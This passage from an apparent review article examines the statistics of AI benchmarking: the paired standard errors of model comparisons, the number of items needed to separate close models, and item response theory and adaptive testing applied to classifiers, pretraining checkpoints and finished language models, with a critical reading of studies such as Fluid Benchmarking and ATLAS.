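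The extra training itself may have made the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before that training by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models were released. For models without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training (τ = 0.78), which suggests that the extra training revealed differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51).

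Testing models after equal preparation shows which one is the best starting point for further training. Someone who wants to use a chatbot as it is needs to know how it performs now, which an ordinary test measures. The method also requires training data for each benchmark and access to each model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which some commercial developers don't readily offer.

### How many items separate close models

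Benchmarks sometimes rank models differently only because of noise. In an invented example by Miller, one model beats another by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark and loses by about 3 points on two others. Only the mathematics result is statistically significant, because that benchmark has 5,000 questions and the others have fewer independent questions.

When two models answer the same items, only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. If u is the share that only model A gets right and v the share that only model B gets right, the standard error of the difference u − v is

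√((u + v − (u − v)²) / n)

Suppose model A answers 70% of 500 items correctly and model B answers 67%. A alone is right on 60 items and B alone on 45, so u = 0.12 and v = 0.09. The standard error of A's lead is √(0.2091/500), or 2.0 points, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1 to 7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points.

Without the item-by-item results, a reader can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks this error is about the same as the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of one of the models and n is the number of items. In the example, this also gives 2.0 points.

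The next table keeps the share of items on which the models differ at 21%.

| True gap | Items for a 50% chance of a significant result | Items for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 320 | 650 |
| 3 points | 890 | 1,820 |
| 1 point | 8,060 | 16,500 |

Many popular benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so they cannot reliably separate models that are a point or two apart. Published error bars may understate this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

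Averaging several answers per question can also make comparisons more precise, without adding items. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and Wang found that this usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy need to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the tester ignores that both answered the same problems. They need to differ by 8 points if the tester compares them problem by problem, and by only 2 to 4 if the tester also averages several answers. Averaging cannot reduce the error from having only 164 problems, so the gain is limited. In an example of Miller's with evenly spread difficulties, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

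Benchmarks are especially slow to run on AI agents, which may work on a single task for a long time. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used stored results to find how much of a benchmark testers must run to tell which of two agents would win on the full benchmark. Huang revealed tasks in random orders and declared a winner only when the evidence was clear and every group of tasks was represented. A partial run counted as sufficient if it gave at most 5% wrong decisions in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided.

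| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Pairs more than 10 points apart | Share of tasks needed to find the winner | Share needed to detect a lead of more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 153 | 108 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 2 | 25% | 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | about 500 | 78 | 54 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | 300 | 276 | 154 | more than 95% | 55% |

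On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the tasks. About 28% of the pairs of agents were within 5 points of each other, and by Wang's rule a lead must be about 4.5 points to stand out on that many tasks if the agents solve 30% of them. Most of the undecided pairs were therefore probably too close for even the full benchmark to separate.

SWE-bench Verified needed six times the share of tasks that AppWorld did, although about 70% of pairs were more than 10 points apart on both. Closeness therefore does not explain the result for SWE-bench Verified, and the requirement to represent every group probably matters more. On the SWE-bench sets, the groups are the software projects that the tasks come from, and a partial run can easily miss a project with few tasks. When Huang relaxed this requirement slightly for SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough.

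Dropping the requirement altogether is risky. On tau-bench, running only the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 12% as much as running the full benchmark, but it always left some groups under-represented and missed four of the five leads of more than 5 points.

### Where adaptive selection could help

Adaptive selection, which Huang did not test, could reduce the noise in comparisons between close models. In the study by Mania and colleagues, all 66 models classified the same 28% of the ImageNet images correctly and another 5% incorrectly. A third of the images therefore could not separate any two of these models, and an adaptive test would mostly skip them. By a rough IRT estimate, the two models 0.2 units apart in the earlier example would each need about 770 perfectly matched items, compared with about 1,270 on a fixed test with evenly spread difficulties if their abilities are near 0.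 None of Huang's four benchmarks contains even 770 items.

An adaptive test does not protect against repeated use. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 0.3, the highest-scoring one will on average appear 0.56 units better than it is. A shorter test increases this overestimate unless it is as precise as the one it replaces.

Ranking reversals that are not due to chance are a deeper problem. In an IRT model with a single ability and positive discriminations, the more able model has the higher chance of success on every item. Its expected score is therefore higher on any benchmark, and only chance can reverse the order. The simpler tagger that won only on new articles does not fit such a model. Neither do language models whose order differs significantly between two benchmarks, unless each benchmark measures its own ability. An adaptive test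 on one of these benchmarks would mainly reproduce that benchmark's ranking with fewer items.

The same applies when models have been prepared unequally for the test or trained on the test items. An item bank built from the old ImageNet photographs would not show that accuracy falls by 11 points or more on new ones. Measuring that drop requires collecting new images.

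## Adaptive tests of classifiers and of language models in training

Most evidence on adaptive tests of AI models comes from replay studies. Researchers start with a response matrix that records every model's answer to every item. They calibrate the items on some of the models, then simulate an adaptive test of each of the others. The simulation looks up the stored answer to each item it selects instead of running the model. The researchers then usually compare the test's estimate with a result from the full benchmark. Replays take little compute and let researchers compare selection rules on the same answers.

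A replay can show how well a short test recovers a stored result, but not whether that result was right. If a model saw the items during training, its full score is too high, and an adaptive test that recovers this score perfectly has the same error. Replays also leave out some noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, but the replay uses one stored answer for both the short test and the full score. As the short test grows, its answers also make up more of the full score, which by itself makes the two agree better.

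### Single cases as items

For a classifier, an item can be a single case, such as one patient's record. In 2016, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues fitted the three-parameter model to the results of 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees and neural networks (*Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*). They added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed. One of their nine datasets, Cassini, consists of 200 artificial points in three classes, and they added noise to 10% of the points.

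The 20 noisy points were the only ones with negative discrimination. Good classifiers had learned the pattern that the noise broke, so they got these points wrong more often than bad classifiers did. In a dataset of 270 heart patients, where no noise had been added, discrimination was usually negative for patients whose features resembled those of the other class.

The classifier that was always right did not get the highest ability estimate. Each answer changes the estimate by an amount that depends on a(y − P), so a right answer lowers it when the item's discrimination, a, is negative. This makes sense if the recorded label is wrong, because only a poor classifier or a cheat would agree with it. But if the label is right and the case is unusual, the formula penalises a classifier for being right. When the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination, the perfect classifier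 ranked first.

Negative discrimination matters for adaptive testing because Fisher information depends on a², so an item with a = −1.6 looks as informative as one with a = 1.6. A program that allowed negative values could choose many of the oddest items in the bank. Both of the larger studies below avoid this by constraining discrimination to be non-negative.

The other parameters were strange too. The guessing parameters of four example points were 0.00, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.71, although all four came from the same three-class problem. The fitted curves made sense only on average, giving the random classifiers a 35% to 36% chance of success, where the class proportions imply 36% (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). One point had a discrimination of 18.7, so its curve rises almost entirely within 0.4 units of ability. Only classifiers inside that band provide evidence about the slope, which makes the estimate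 unreliable, yet an adaptive program would give such an item high priority.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested that an adaptive test of about a dozen cases could estimate a classifier's ability well, but they did not try one. Item response theory (IRT) gives the same number for a standard error of 0.3, assuming that every item's difficulty perfectly matches the classifier's ability and that its discrimination, a, is 2. A longer study by Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, *Item response theory in AI* (2019), compared the IRT parameters with other measures of difficulty, but it did not include an adaptive test either.

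Kline and Lee (2023), in *Machine Learning Capability*, compared an adaptive test with an ordinary random split of 70% for training and 30% for testing. They used records of 8,078 intensive-care patients, half of whom had died in hospital, and 3,278 signals from space, half of them from pulsars. Their method needs no response matrix. It treats a case's features as if they were exam answers. For example, each abnormal laboratory value moves a patient towards the "died" end of a scale. A patient who died despite healthy-looking values counts as a hard case.

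Kline and Lee report that the adaptive test needed less than 1% of the data and was 22 to 60 times as efficient in computation. The practical gain is smaller than it sounds, since a small neural network can classify a few thousand cases almost instantly. The method also doesn't reduce labelling, because the program tests each class separately and so needs a case's label before choosing it. The difficulties assigned to the cases may also be wrong for a particular network, since a case may be easy for it because of a combination of features that the scale leaves out.

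### Whole datasets as items

Adaptive selection can save more when each item is a whole dataset, because every new dataset requires another training run. Song and Flach (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing*, tested 72 models, made up of nine common methods with eight settings each, on 165 classification datasets. They ran each model ten times per dataset, using a different half-and-half split each time. Each response was a score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, so they adapted the logistic IRT model to continuous scores. They compared it with an existing model based on the beta distribution, which already handles such scores and allows more varied curve shapes.

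They then tested five classifiers, including gradient boosting, which was not in the calibration data. After each dataset, the program re-estimated the classifier's ability and predicted its results on the datasets. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted accuracies for gradient boosting, in percentage points. "Adaptive" here means that the program selected datasets by Fisher information.

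| Datasets tested | Logistic, adaptive | Logistic, random order | Beta, adaptive | Beta, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 150 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The error was about 8 points after one well-chosen dataset, and testing more datasets did not reduce it, because a single ability value cannot represent how a method suits some datasets better than others. For the 72 calibration models, the typical error on held-back results was about 1.5 points, so curves fitted to known methods seem to describe a new method much less well.

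In Song and Flach's tests, selection by Fisher information converged sooner than random order in 36 of 60 cases, later in 17 and at the same point in 7. The cases covered five classifiers, six performance measures and two IRT models, and a test counted as converged once its error stayed within about 5% of the final value. In one case, selection by Fisher information needed 36 datasets to converge and random order needed 10. Song and Flach recommend running the different orders side by side, so that the fastest is always among them. However, a tester can only tell which order converged first after testing all the datasets, which removes the saving.

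### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues applied adaptive testing to language models during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Developers save copies of the model during this phase, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether training is going well. They run so many of these tests that each one has to use little compute.

Fluid Benchmarking is a standard adaptive test with a two-parameter item response model, MAP estimates and a fixed number of items. Its developers calibrated it on the results of 102 language models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks: ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning), MMLU, and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They included only pretrained models without fine-tuning, because many fine-tuned versions of one model could skew the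 calibration. They also excluded models related to those they planned to test.

The test models were Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. Each had between 61 and 94 checkpoints, for a total of 467 across the six models. Testing every checkpoint on six benchmarks gave 2,802 checkpoint-benchmark pairs and more than 13 million answers to individual items.

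Hofmann and colleagues judged the method on four qualities. They tested efficiency by varying the test length from 10 to 500 items. They tested validity by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill, pairing ARC Challenge with MMLU and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. They always ranked models on the second benchmark by accuracy. A model that ranks 30th on the first benchmark and 40th on the second has a rank distance of 10.

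They measured noise by how much a model's score x moves up and down over its n checkpoints, relative to its overall change:

n/(n − 1) × Σ|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / |xₙ − x₁|

A steady rise gives a value just above 1. Finally, they measured saturation by the absolute rank correlation between checkpoint order and score. A value near 1 means the benchmark scores still show a steady trend.

To separate the effect of IRT scoring from that of adaptive selection, they compared accuracy on random items, IRT ability estimated from random items, and the full adaptive test.

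| Measure | Items | Random, accuracy | Random, IRT | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Noise (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness of trend (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
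| | 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank prediction. With 100 items, it cut the rank distance by 6.3 places, and adaptive selection cut it by another 1.9. Most of the reduction in noise came from adaptive selection, which lowered it by 11.7, compared with 2.0 for IRT scoring. On three of the six benchmarks, IRT scoring of random items increased the noise. On HellaSwag, it tripled the noise from 3.8 to 12.0, and adaptive selection brought it down to 2.0. The theory predicts lower noise for more informative items.

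By these measures, 50 adaptive items did better than 500 random ones scored by accuracy. The abstract's larger claim, that adaptive testing gives better results with fifty times fewer items, is about MMLU. Averaged over all benchmarks, 10 adaptive items did slightly worse than 500 random ones on all three measures. The table contains some chance variation, since accuracy on random items predicted ranks worse with 100 items than with 50.

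Even a tenfold saving is far more than the 40% to 65% in the theoretical examples, which gave every item the same discrimination. Real benchmarks contain many items that discriminate poorly, which a random sample includes and an adaptive program skips. A good fixed test could also skip them, so the comparison with random items does not show how much of the gain comes from adapting to each model.

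The gain in precision also allows tests to vary in length. In one example, a test of OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag stopped once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. It used about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. If two models are one such gap apart and both have that standard error, the test ranks them correctly only about 76% of the time. For a gap of that size to be statistically significant, the test would need nearly eight times as much information about each model.

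### Mislabelled items

MMLU contains some questions with wrong answer keys, and a project called MMLU-Redux has marked many of them. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 such questions in a test of 100 random items and 0.01 in an adaptive test of the same length. The adaptive program had no access to the MMLU-Redux labels. It rarely selected the faulty questions because they had low discrimination.

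This is a useful side effect, but bad questions that make up less than 1% of a test can change an accuracy score by only about a point, so it cannot explain why the rank distance fell by half. Low discrimination is also an imperfect sign of a bad question. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) prints the three GSM8K problems whose results had the most negative correlation with the models' overall scores. All three are ordinary word problems with correct answer keys, and few models solved them. On HellaSwag, the items with low discrimination tended to have shorter prompts.

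### Whether the measures favour ability

The noise measure is the ratio of a score's total movement between checkpoints to its overall change, so stretching the whole scale evenly does not affect it. But the ability scale stretches accuracy unevenly, spreading out scores near 0% and 100%, which can change the ratio. Dividing by overall change is a bigger problem. Suppose a score moves by an average of 1 point between consecutive checkpoints, over 80 checkpoints. If the model gains 40 points over the whole run, the noise figure is about 2. If it gains only 2 points, the figure is about 40, although the score is no more erratic. A few flat curves can therefore dominate the average.

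This probably explains why accuracy on the full benchmark had a noise figure of 23.8, more than twice the 10.2 for 500 random items, even though more items should make a score less erratic. Hofmann and colleagues use the 23.8 to argue that an adaptive test can beat the full benchmark even when there is no need to limit the number of items, but the figure may be due more to the ratio than to the benchmark.

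The trend measure is safer because it depends only on the order of the scores. On that measure, the adaptive test with 500 items scored 0.88 and full-benchmark accuracy scored 0.85. The rank distances were also close, at 8.3 and 9.1. The adaptive test's advantage is therefore mostly over short random tests, and it is small when the tester can run the full benchmark.

The comparison of adaptive with random item selection is more convincing when both use IRT scores, because the results are then on the same scale. With 100 items, adaptive selection reduced the noise from 17.8 to 6.1 and raised the steadiness of the trend from 0.71 to 0.85. However, two checkpoints of nearly equal ability get nearly the same adaptive test, which keeps much of the advantage of paired comparison. If the random method drew new items for every checkpoint, the change of items caused part of its extra noise.

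A smooth curve can still be wrong, as Hofmann and colleagues found when they first used a single ability for all six benchmarks. Amber's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell during training, but its estimated ability rose because the single-ability model gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore calibrated each benchmark separately. Models with two to five abilities per benchmark did not fit consistently better than models with one.

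Rank prediction is the fairest test of IRT scoring, since the predicted rank is based on accuracy, not on estimated ability. The gain from IRT scoring depended heavily on the model. With 100 items, it cut the rank distance for Pythia-2.8B from 23.1 to 8.3, and the two Pythia models account for about three quarters of the average improvement. For K2-65B, the largest model, IRT scoring made almost no difference (5.1 and 5.2), while adaptive selection reduced the distance to 2.1.

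### The dispute over IRT-based short tests

A year before Fluid Benchmarking, Madaan and colleagues wrote of the "false promise" of IRT for language models. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. Score differences between such models are mostly due to chance, so a developer comparing two training methods wants a benchmark that keeps those differences small. When Madaan and colleagues replaced three benchmarks with 100-item versions from tinyBenchmarks, the fixed short tests by Polo and colleagues, they found much larger differences than on the full benchmarks.

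They did not compare these short tests with 100 random items, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the differences between the ten models came entirely from unrelated changes on individual items, cutting a benchmark from N items to 100 would multiply the spread by √(N/100). Any real differences in overall ability would make the increase smaller, so this is an upper estimate for random items.

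| Benchmark | Items | Spread on full benchmark (points) | Spread on 100 chosen items | Upper estimate for 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.1 |

The extra noise is therefore no more than one might expect from any 100 items, so IRT did not create most of it. A second version, which blends the observed score with IRT predictions, had spreads of 1.86, 1.49 and 2.42, so on GSM8K and HellaSwag it was no better than the estimate for random items.

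Madaan and colleagues also ranked 70 models with the short tests. On ARC Challenge, 12% of pairs changed order compared with the full benchmark. Among the 14 best models, 15% of pairs changed order on HellaSwag, or 31% with the blended score. They conclude, reasonably for practical purposes, that such a test can estimate one model's average score but is a poor way to choose between similar models.

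In reply, Hofmann and colleagues argue that the problem is giving every model the same items. They confirm that fixed short tests built with IRT can be noisy. On their measure of noise, tinyBenchmarks scored 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items and 6.1 for the adaptive test. This answers the claim that IRT inevitably adds noise, but it leaves the other two findings open, because they measured noise from one checkpoint to the next within a single run. They did not compare repeated runs with different starting values or count how many pairs of finished models changed order.

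Testers can also reduce noise without IRT. On MMLU, the ten models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, and no choice of items can reveal much about a model that is guessing. Madaan and colleagues changed the format so that the model judged the text of each answer instead of picking a letter. Steadiness, measured by a rank correlation similar to the trend measure above, rose from 0.09 to 0.95. In the other study, adaptive selection raised the trend measure on MMLU only from 0.56 to 0.67. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the question format deserves attention before the selection rule. Scoring the probability that a model gives to its answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong, also helped on most benchmarks.

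### From checkpoints to finished models

In theory, adaptive testing has the largest advantage over a fixed test when the models' abilities vary widely, as they do over a training run. The advantage measured on checkpoints is therefore likely to overstate the advantage on a leaderboard of finished models with similar abilities.

The 2,802 results are also not fully independent, because they come from six training runs and each checkpoint resembles the ones before and after it. Neighbouring checkpoints mostly differ on a few items, whereas two finished models from different developers may have quite different strengths. A single ability score therefore summarises the differences between neighbouring checkpoints better than the differences between such models.

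The two-parameter model does not account for guessing, so an early checkpoint's lucky guesses count as evidence of ability. Guessing is less of a problem with a finished model, and the greater risk is that it is stronger than every model in the calibration data.

Hofmann and colleagues expect Fluid Benchmarking to be useful after pretraining as well, but they did not test this. All their calibration and test models had only been pretrained, whereas the chatbots people usually compare have also been trained to follow instructions.

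## Adaptive tests of finished language models

Five studies have tried adaptive tests on finished language models. ATLAS, the system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, covers the most models. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses questions from an exam for medical students. Balkır and colleagues rank models on tasks such as translation and summarising, where an answer earns a score between 0 and 1. Two 2026 papers apply the method to safety benchmarks, on which the "right" answer is usually a safe one: *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, by Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues.

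| Study | Models tested | Items calibrated on | Average adaptive test | Result to be matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* | 386 to 521 per benchmark | 3,467 to 4,680 models | 30 to 89 items | Ability and accuracy on the full bank |
| Medical study | 38 | Over 40,000 students | 37 items | Ability on the full bank |
| Balkır and colleagues | 4 at a time, from 21 | The other 17 models | About 22 items | Ranking by full score |
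| Spagliardi and colleagues | 10 at a time, from 29 to 82 | The other 19 to 72 models | 6 to 78 items on five of six benchmarks | Ranking by full score |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | A quarter of up to 192 | The other three quarters | 10 items or more | Full score and ranking |

Four of the studies are replays of stored answers. The medical study gave each model the full bank and then a separate adaptive test.

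### A saving measured against the full bank

ATLAS used language models' answers to five benchmarks, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. It removed items that more than 95% of models got right and items whose results barely correlated with the models' total scores. This left about 5,600 of HellaSwag's 10,000 items. ATLAS then fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of 90% of the language models and tested the other 10%.

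ATLAS used a target standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Choosing between 0.2 and 0.3 made little difference, because the minimum of 30 items was usually enough to meet both targets. The next table compares the results for the 0.1 target with those for 100 random items. Errors in the table are mean absolute errors, and those for accuracy are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random |
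|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The paper's headline claim is that ATLAS uses up to 90% fewer items than the full bank. A test of 100 random items uses 84% to 98% fewer. The random items were nearly as accurate as ATLAS on WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, and more accurate on GSM8K and ARC.

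ATLAS used fewer than 100 items, so this comparison slightly disadvantages it. If the error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, random samples as short as the ATLAS tests would have errors of about 3.0 points on TruthfulQA, 3.7 on HellaSwag, and 3.1 on both GSM8K and ARC. ATLAS would be clearly better on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, worse on GSM8K, and about equal on ARC.

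The paper's "Information Efficiency Score" multiplies a method's error, relative to that of 100 random items, by its number of items divided by 100. Lower is better, and ATLAS has the lowest score on every benchmark. But the score favours short tests of any kind. Random sampling error falls with the square root of the number of items, so 30 random items have 1.83 times the error of 100 but score 0.55, compared with 1 for the larger sample.

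On WinoGrande, p-IRT probably made the accuracy estimates worse. The paper uses this formula, which fills in untested items with predictions, to estimate accuracy for every method, including random selection. The reported errors were 4.8 and 4.9 points, whereas the plain average of 100 random items from a bank of 1,045 would miss by at most 3.8 points on average, whatever the model's accuracy. Two fixed short tests of 100 and 133 items, also scored with p-IRT, missed by 5.0 and 5.4 points.

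The choice of IRT model can matter more than the number of items. Dropping the guessing parameter reduced the error on WinoGrande to 3.6 points with only 51 items, but on ARC it more than doubled the error, to 6.8 points, even though the tests grew to 135 items. A tester without the full results would not know which version to trust.

Most of the saving disappears when the item bank is small, as the theory predicts. The team ran ATLAS separately on the subjects of MMLU, most of which have 70 to 300 items left after filtering. At the strictest target, the anatomy test used 100 of its 113 items, and in several subjects every model received every item. The professional law test used only 27 of its 518 items.

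### When the reference shares the IRT model

The results for ability are better. ATLAS's ability estimates had a lower error than estimates from 100 random items on four benchmarks, and the same error on GSM8K. On HellaSwag, ATLAS used 41 items, and matching its error would take roughly 230 random ones.

However, the reference is the ability that the same IRT model assigns to the full set of answers, using the same item parameters. If the IRT model describes an item badly, that flaw affects both the short test and the reference. A low error therefore shows that the short test reproduces the IRT estimate, but not whether that estimate is a good measure of the language model.

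The reference also depends on the estimator used to calculate it. The team first used a weighted likelihood estimator, a version of maximum likelihood that corrects for bias. When they used the EAP estimator instead, the error on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087. The adaptive tests had not changed, so the two full-bank estimates must differ by at least 0.07 on average, although both use the same answers to 5,600 items.

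Reported standard errors can also be too small. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average absolute error of about 0.08. The actual error was close to that on TruthfulQA and ARC, but on WinoGrande and GSM8K it was between 0.136 and 0.155, whichever reference the team used. One likely cause is capitalisation on chance. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, the items must have an average discrimination of at least 3.1, and estimates that high are often above the true value.

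### Three claims about rankings

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also argues that it is better to rank models by ability than by accuracy. Its three supporting results come from scoring fixed sets of answers both ways, so none of them involves adaptive selection.

The first is that 23% to 31% of models moved by more than ten places, a very small move in lists of roughly 4,000. The true reordering may well be larger than this figure suggests. On TruthfulQA, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation (a rank correlation based on the squared differences in rank) of 0.97. In a list of n models, a correlation of ρ corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about

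n√((1 − ρ)/6)

Among 4,866 models, that is about 340 places. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ARC, 71.3% and 71.4%, ranked 270th and 2,612th by ability. The first got more of the hard items right, and the second got more of the easy ones. The two scoring formulas therefore produce quite different rankings, whichever is right.

The second claim is that ability gives more stable rankings than accuracy. The team repeatedly split each benchmark's items into two random halves, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings. On WinoGrande, the Spearman correlation between halves was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that gain is roughly equivalent to making the test three times as long. The gain was smaller on the other benchmarks, and on ARC it was equivalent to making the test about 1.4 times as long.

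Some of this gain is expected, because IRT gives less weight to noisy items. But if the weights came from the main calibration, as seems likely, they already reflected how well the items in one half agreed with those in the other. Calibrating each half separately, on different models, would be a stricter test. Consistency also doesn't establish validity, since a scoring formula can reliably measure the wrong thing.

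The third claim is that ability agrees better than accuracy across related benchmarks. The correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics was 0.504 for accuracy and 0.738 for ability. Between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry, it was 0.439 for accuracy and 0.904 for ability. This is the best evidence for any of the three claims, because the differences are large and come from outside the benchmark being scored. But the paper reports only two pairs and doesn't explain why it chose them, when MMLU's 57 subjects alone form 1,596. It also compares accuracy with accuracy and ability with ability, whereas Hofmann and colleagues used a harder test in which ability on one benchmark had to predict accuracy on another.

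Ability rankings also depend on the measurement model. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 open language models on four sets of mathematics problems. They added the length of each model's written reasoning to the IRT model, and the resulting rankings differed from those of ordinary IRT.

### Items calibrated on medical students

The medical study calibrated its 2,815 multiple-choice questions on answers from more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year medical students rather than from AI models. The questions come from a secret Chinese item bank. The study tested 38 language models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The adaptive test used the two-parameter item response model and stopped at a standard error of 0.3.

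The adaptive test needed 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the item bank. The average time per model fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. Ability estimates from the adaptive test and the full bank correlated at 0.988.

In a simulation with artificial test takers, adaptive selection needed 58 items to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random selection needed 89. This 35% saving over random selection shows the benefit of adaptation much better than the 98.7% saving over the full bank.

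The item bank was too easy for the best models. Its difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and its hardest item is at 1.44, below o1's ability of 2.25. With enough hard items, an adaptive test would have led o1 to answer only about half correctly. Instead, o1 answered 90% correctly and needed 73 items, compared with about 23 for models near the middle of the scale. The bank would probably be even easier for newer models.

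The study also reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. Such exact agreement is unlikely, because 14 pairs of neighbouring models were at most 0.02 units apart, and a test with a standard error of 0.3 would order each pair correctly only about half the time. The typical gap between adaptive and full-bank estimates was 0.15, half of what the stopping rule implies.

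Some individual results look odd too. o1-mini got 88% of its 42 adaptive items right and received an ability of 1.43, while minimax-m1 got 75% of its 48 items right and received 1.83. The items in the bank are so similar in difficulty that both models should have received much the same ones. The table may list the adaptive abilities in descending order instead of beside the models they belong to, which could explain the mismatch. In that case, the correlation of 0.988 would also be too high, but the correlation of 0.912 between raw accuracies on the two tests would not be affected.

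The study also tested 34 of the models on 141 open-ended medical questions from outside its item bank, and two other language models graded the answers. These scores correlated at 0.83 with the ability estimates from the adaptive test, which suggests that the multiple-choice test measures more than exam technique. The correlation does not show that the ability estimates predict open-ended answers better than plain accuracy would.

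### Scores between right and wrong

An adaptive test normally needs answers that are either right or wrong, but a translation or a summary can be partly good. Balkır and colleagues replace the chance of a right answer with an expected score μ, which follows the same logistic curve. They assume that actual scores vary around μ in a normal distribution with variance

kμ(1 − μ)

The constant k, estimated for each dataset and scoring method, measures how noisy the scores are. The information from one item is approximately μ(1 − μ)/k. This is the two-parameter formula with 1/k in place of a², so the rest of the adaptive procedure stays the same. Because all items share one value of k, the program selects them by difficulty alone. This prevents it from favouring items whose discrimination is overestimated, but also from favouring items that do discriminate better.

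The study covered 21 models and five datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each of five rounds, the program was calibrated on 17 models and then ranked the other four. Its budget equalled the cost of 20 items per model. When two neighbours in the ranking were hard to separate, the program gave the next item to whichever model offered more new information relative to the cost of testing it.

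Average agreement with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.75 for the adaptive test, 0.71 for a fixed short test of the same cost and 0.62 for random items. The adaptive test ordered about 87% of pairs of models correctly, the fixed test 85% and random items 81%. The adaptive and fixed tests each did best on four of the nine combinations, and random items did best on one. With only four models per round, the adaptive test's lead of two percentage points over the fixed test could easily be due to chance.

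The adaptive test has the advantage of showing which parts of its ranking are uncertain. When it ordered a pair of models with at least 95% confidence, the order was right 99% of the time. But it reached that level for only half the pairs and counted the rest as ties, whereas the full data left about a quarter of the pairs tied.

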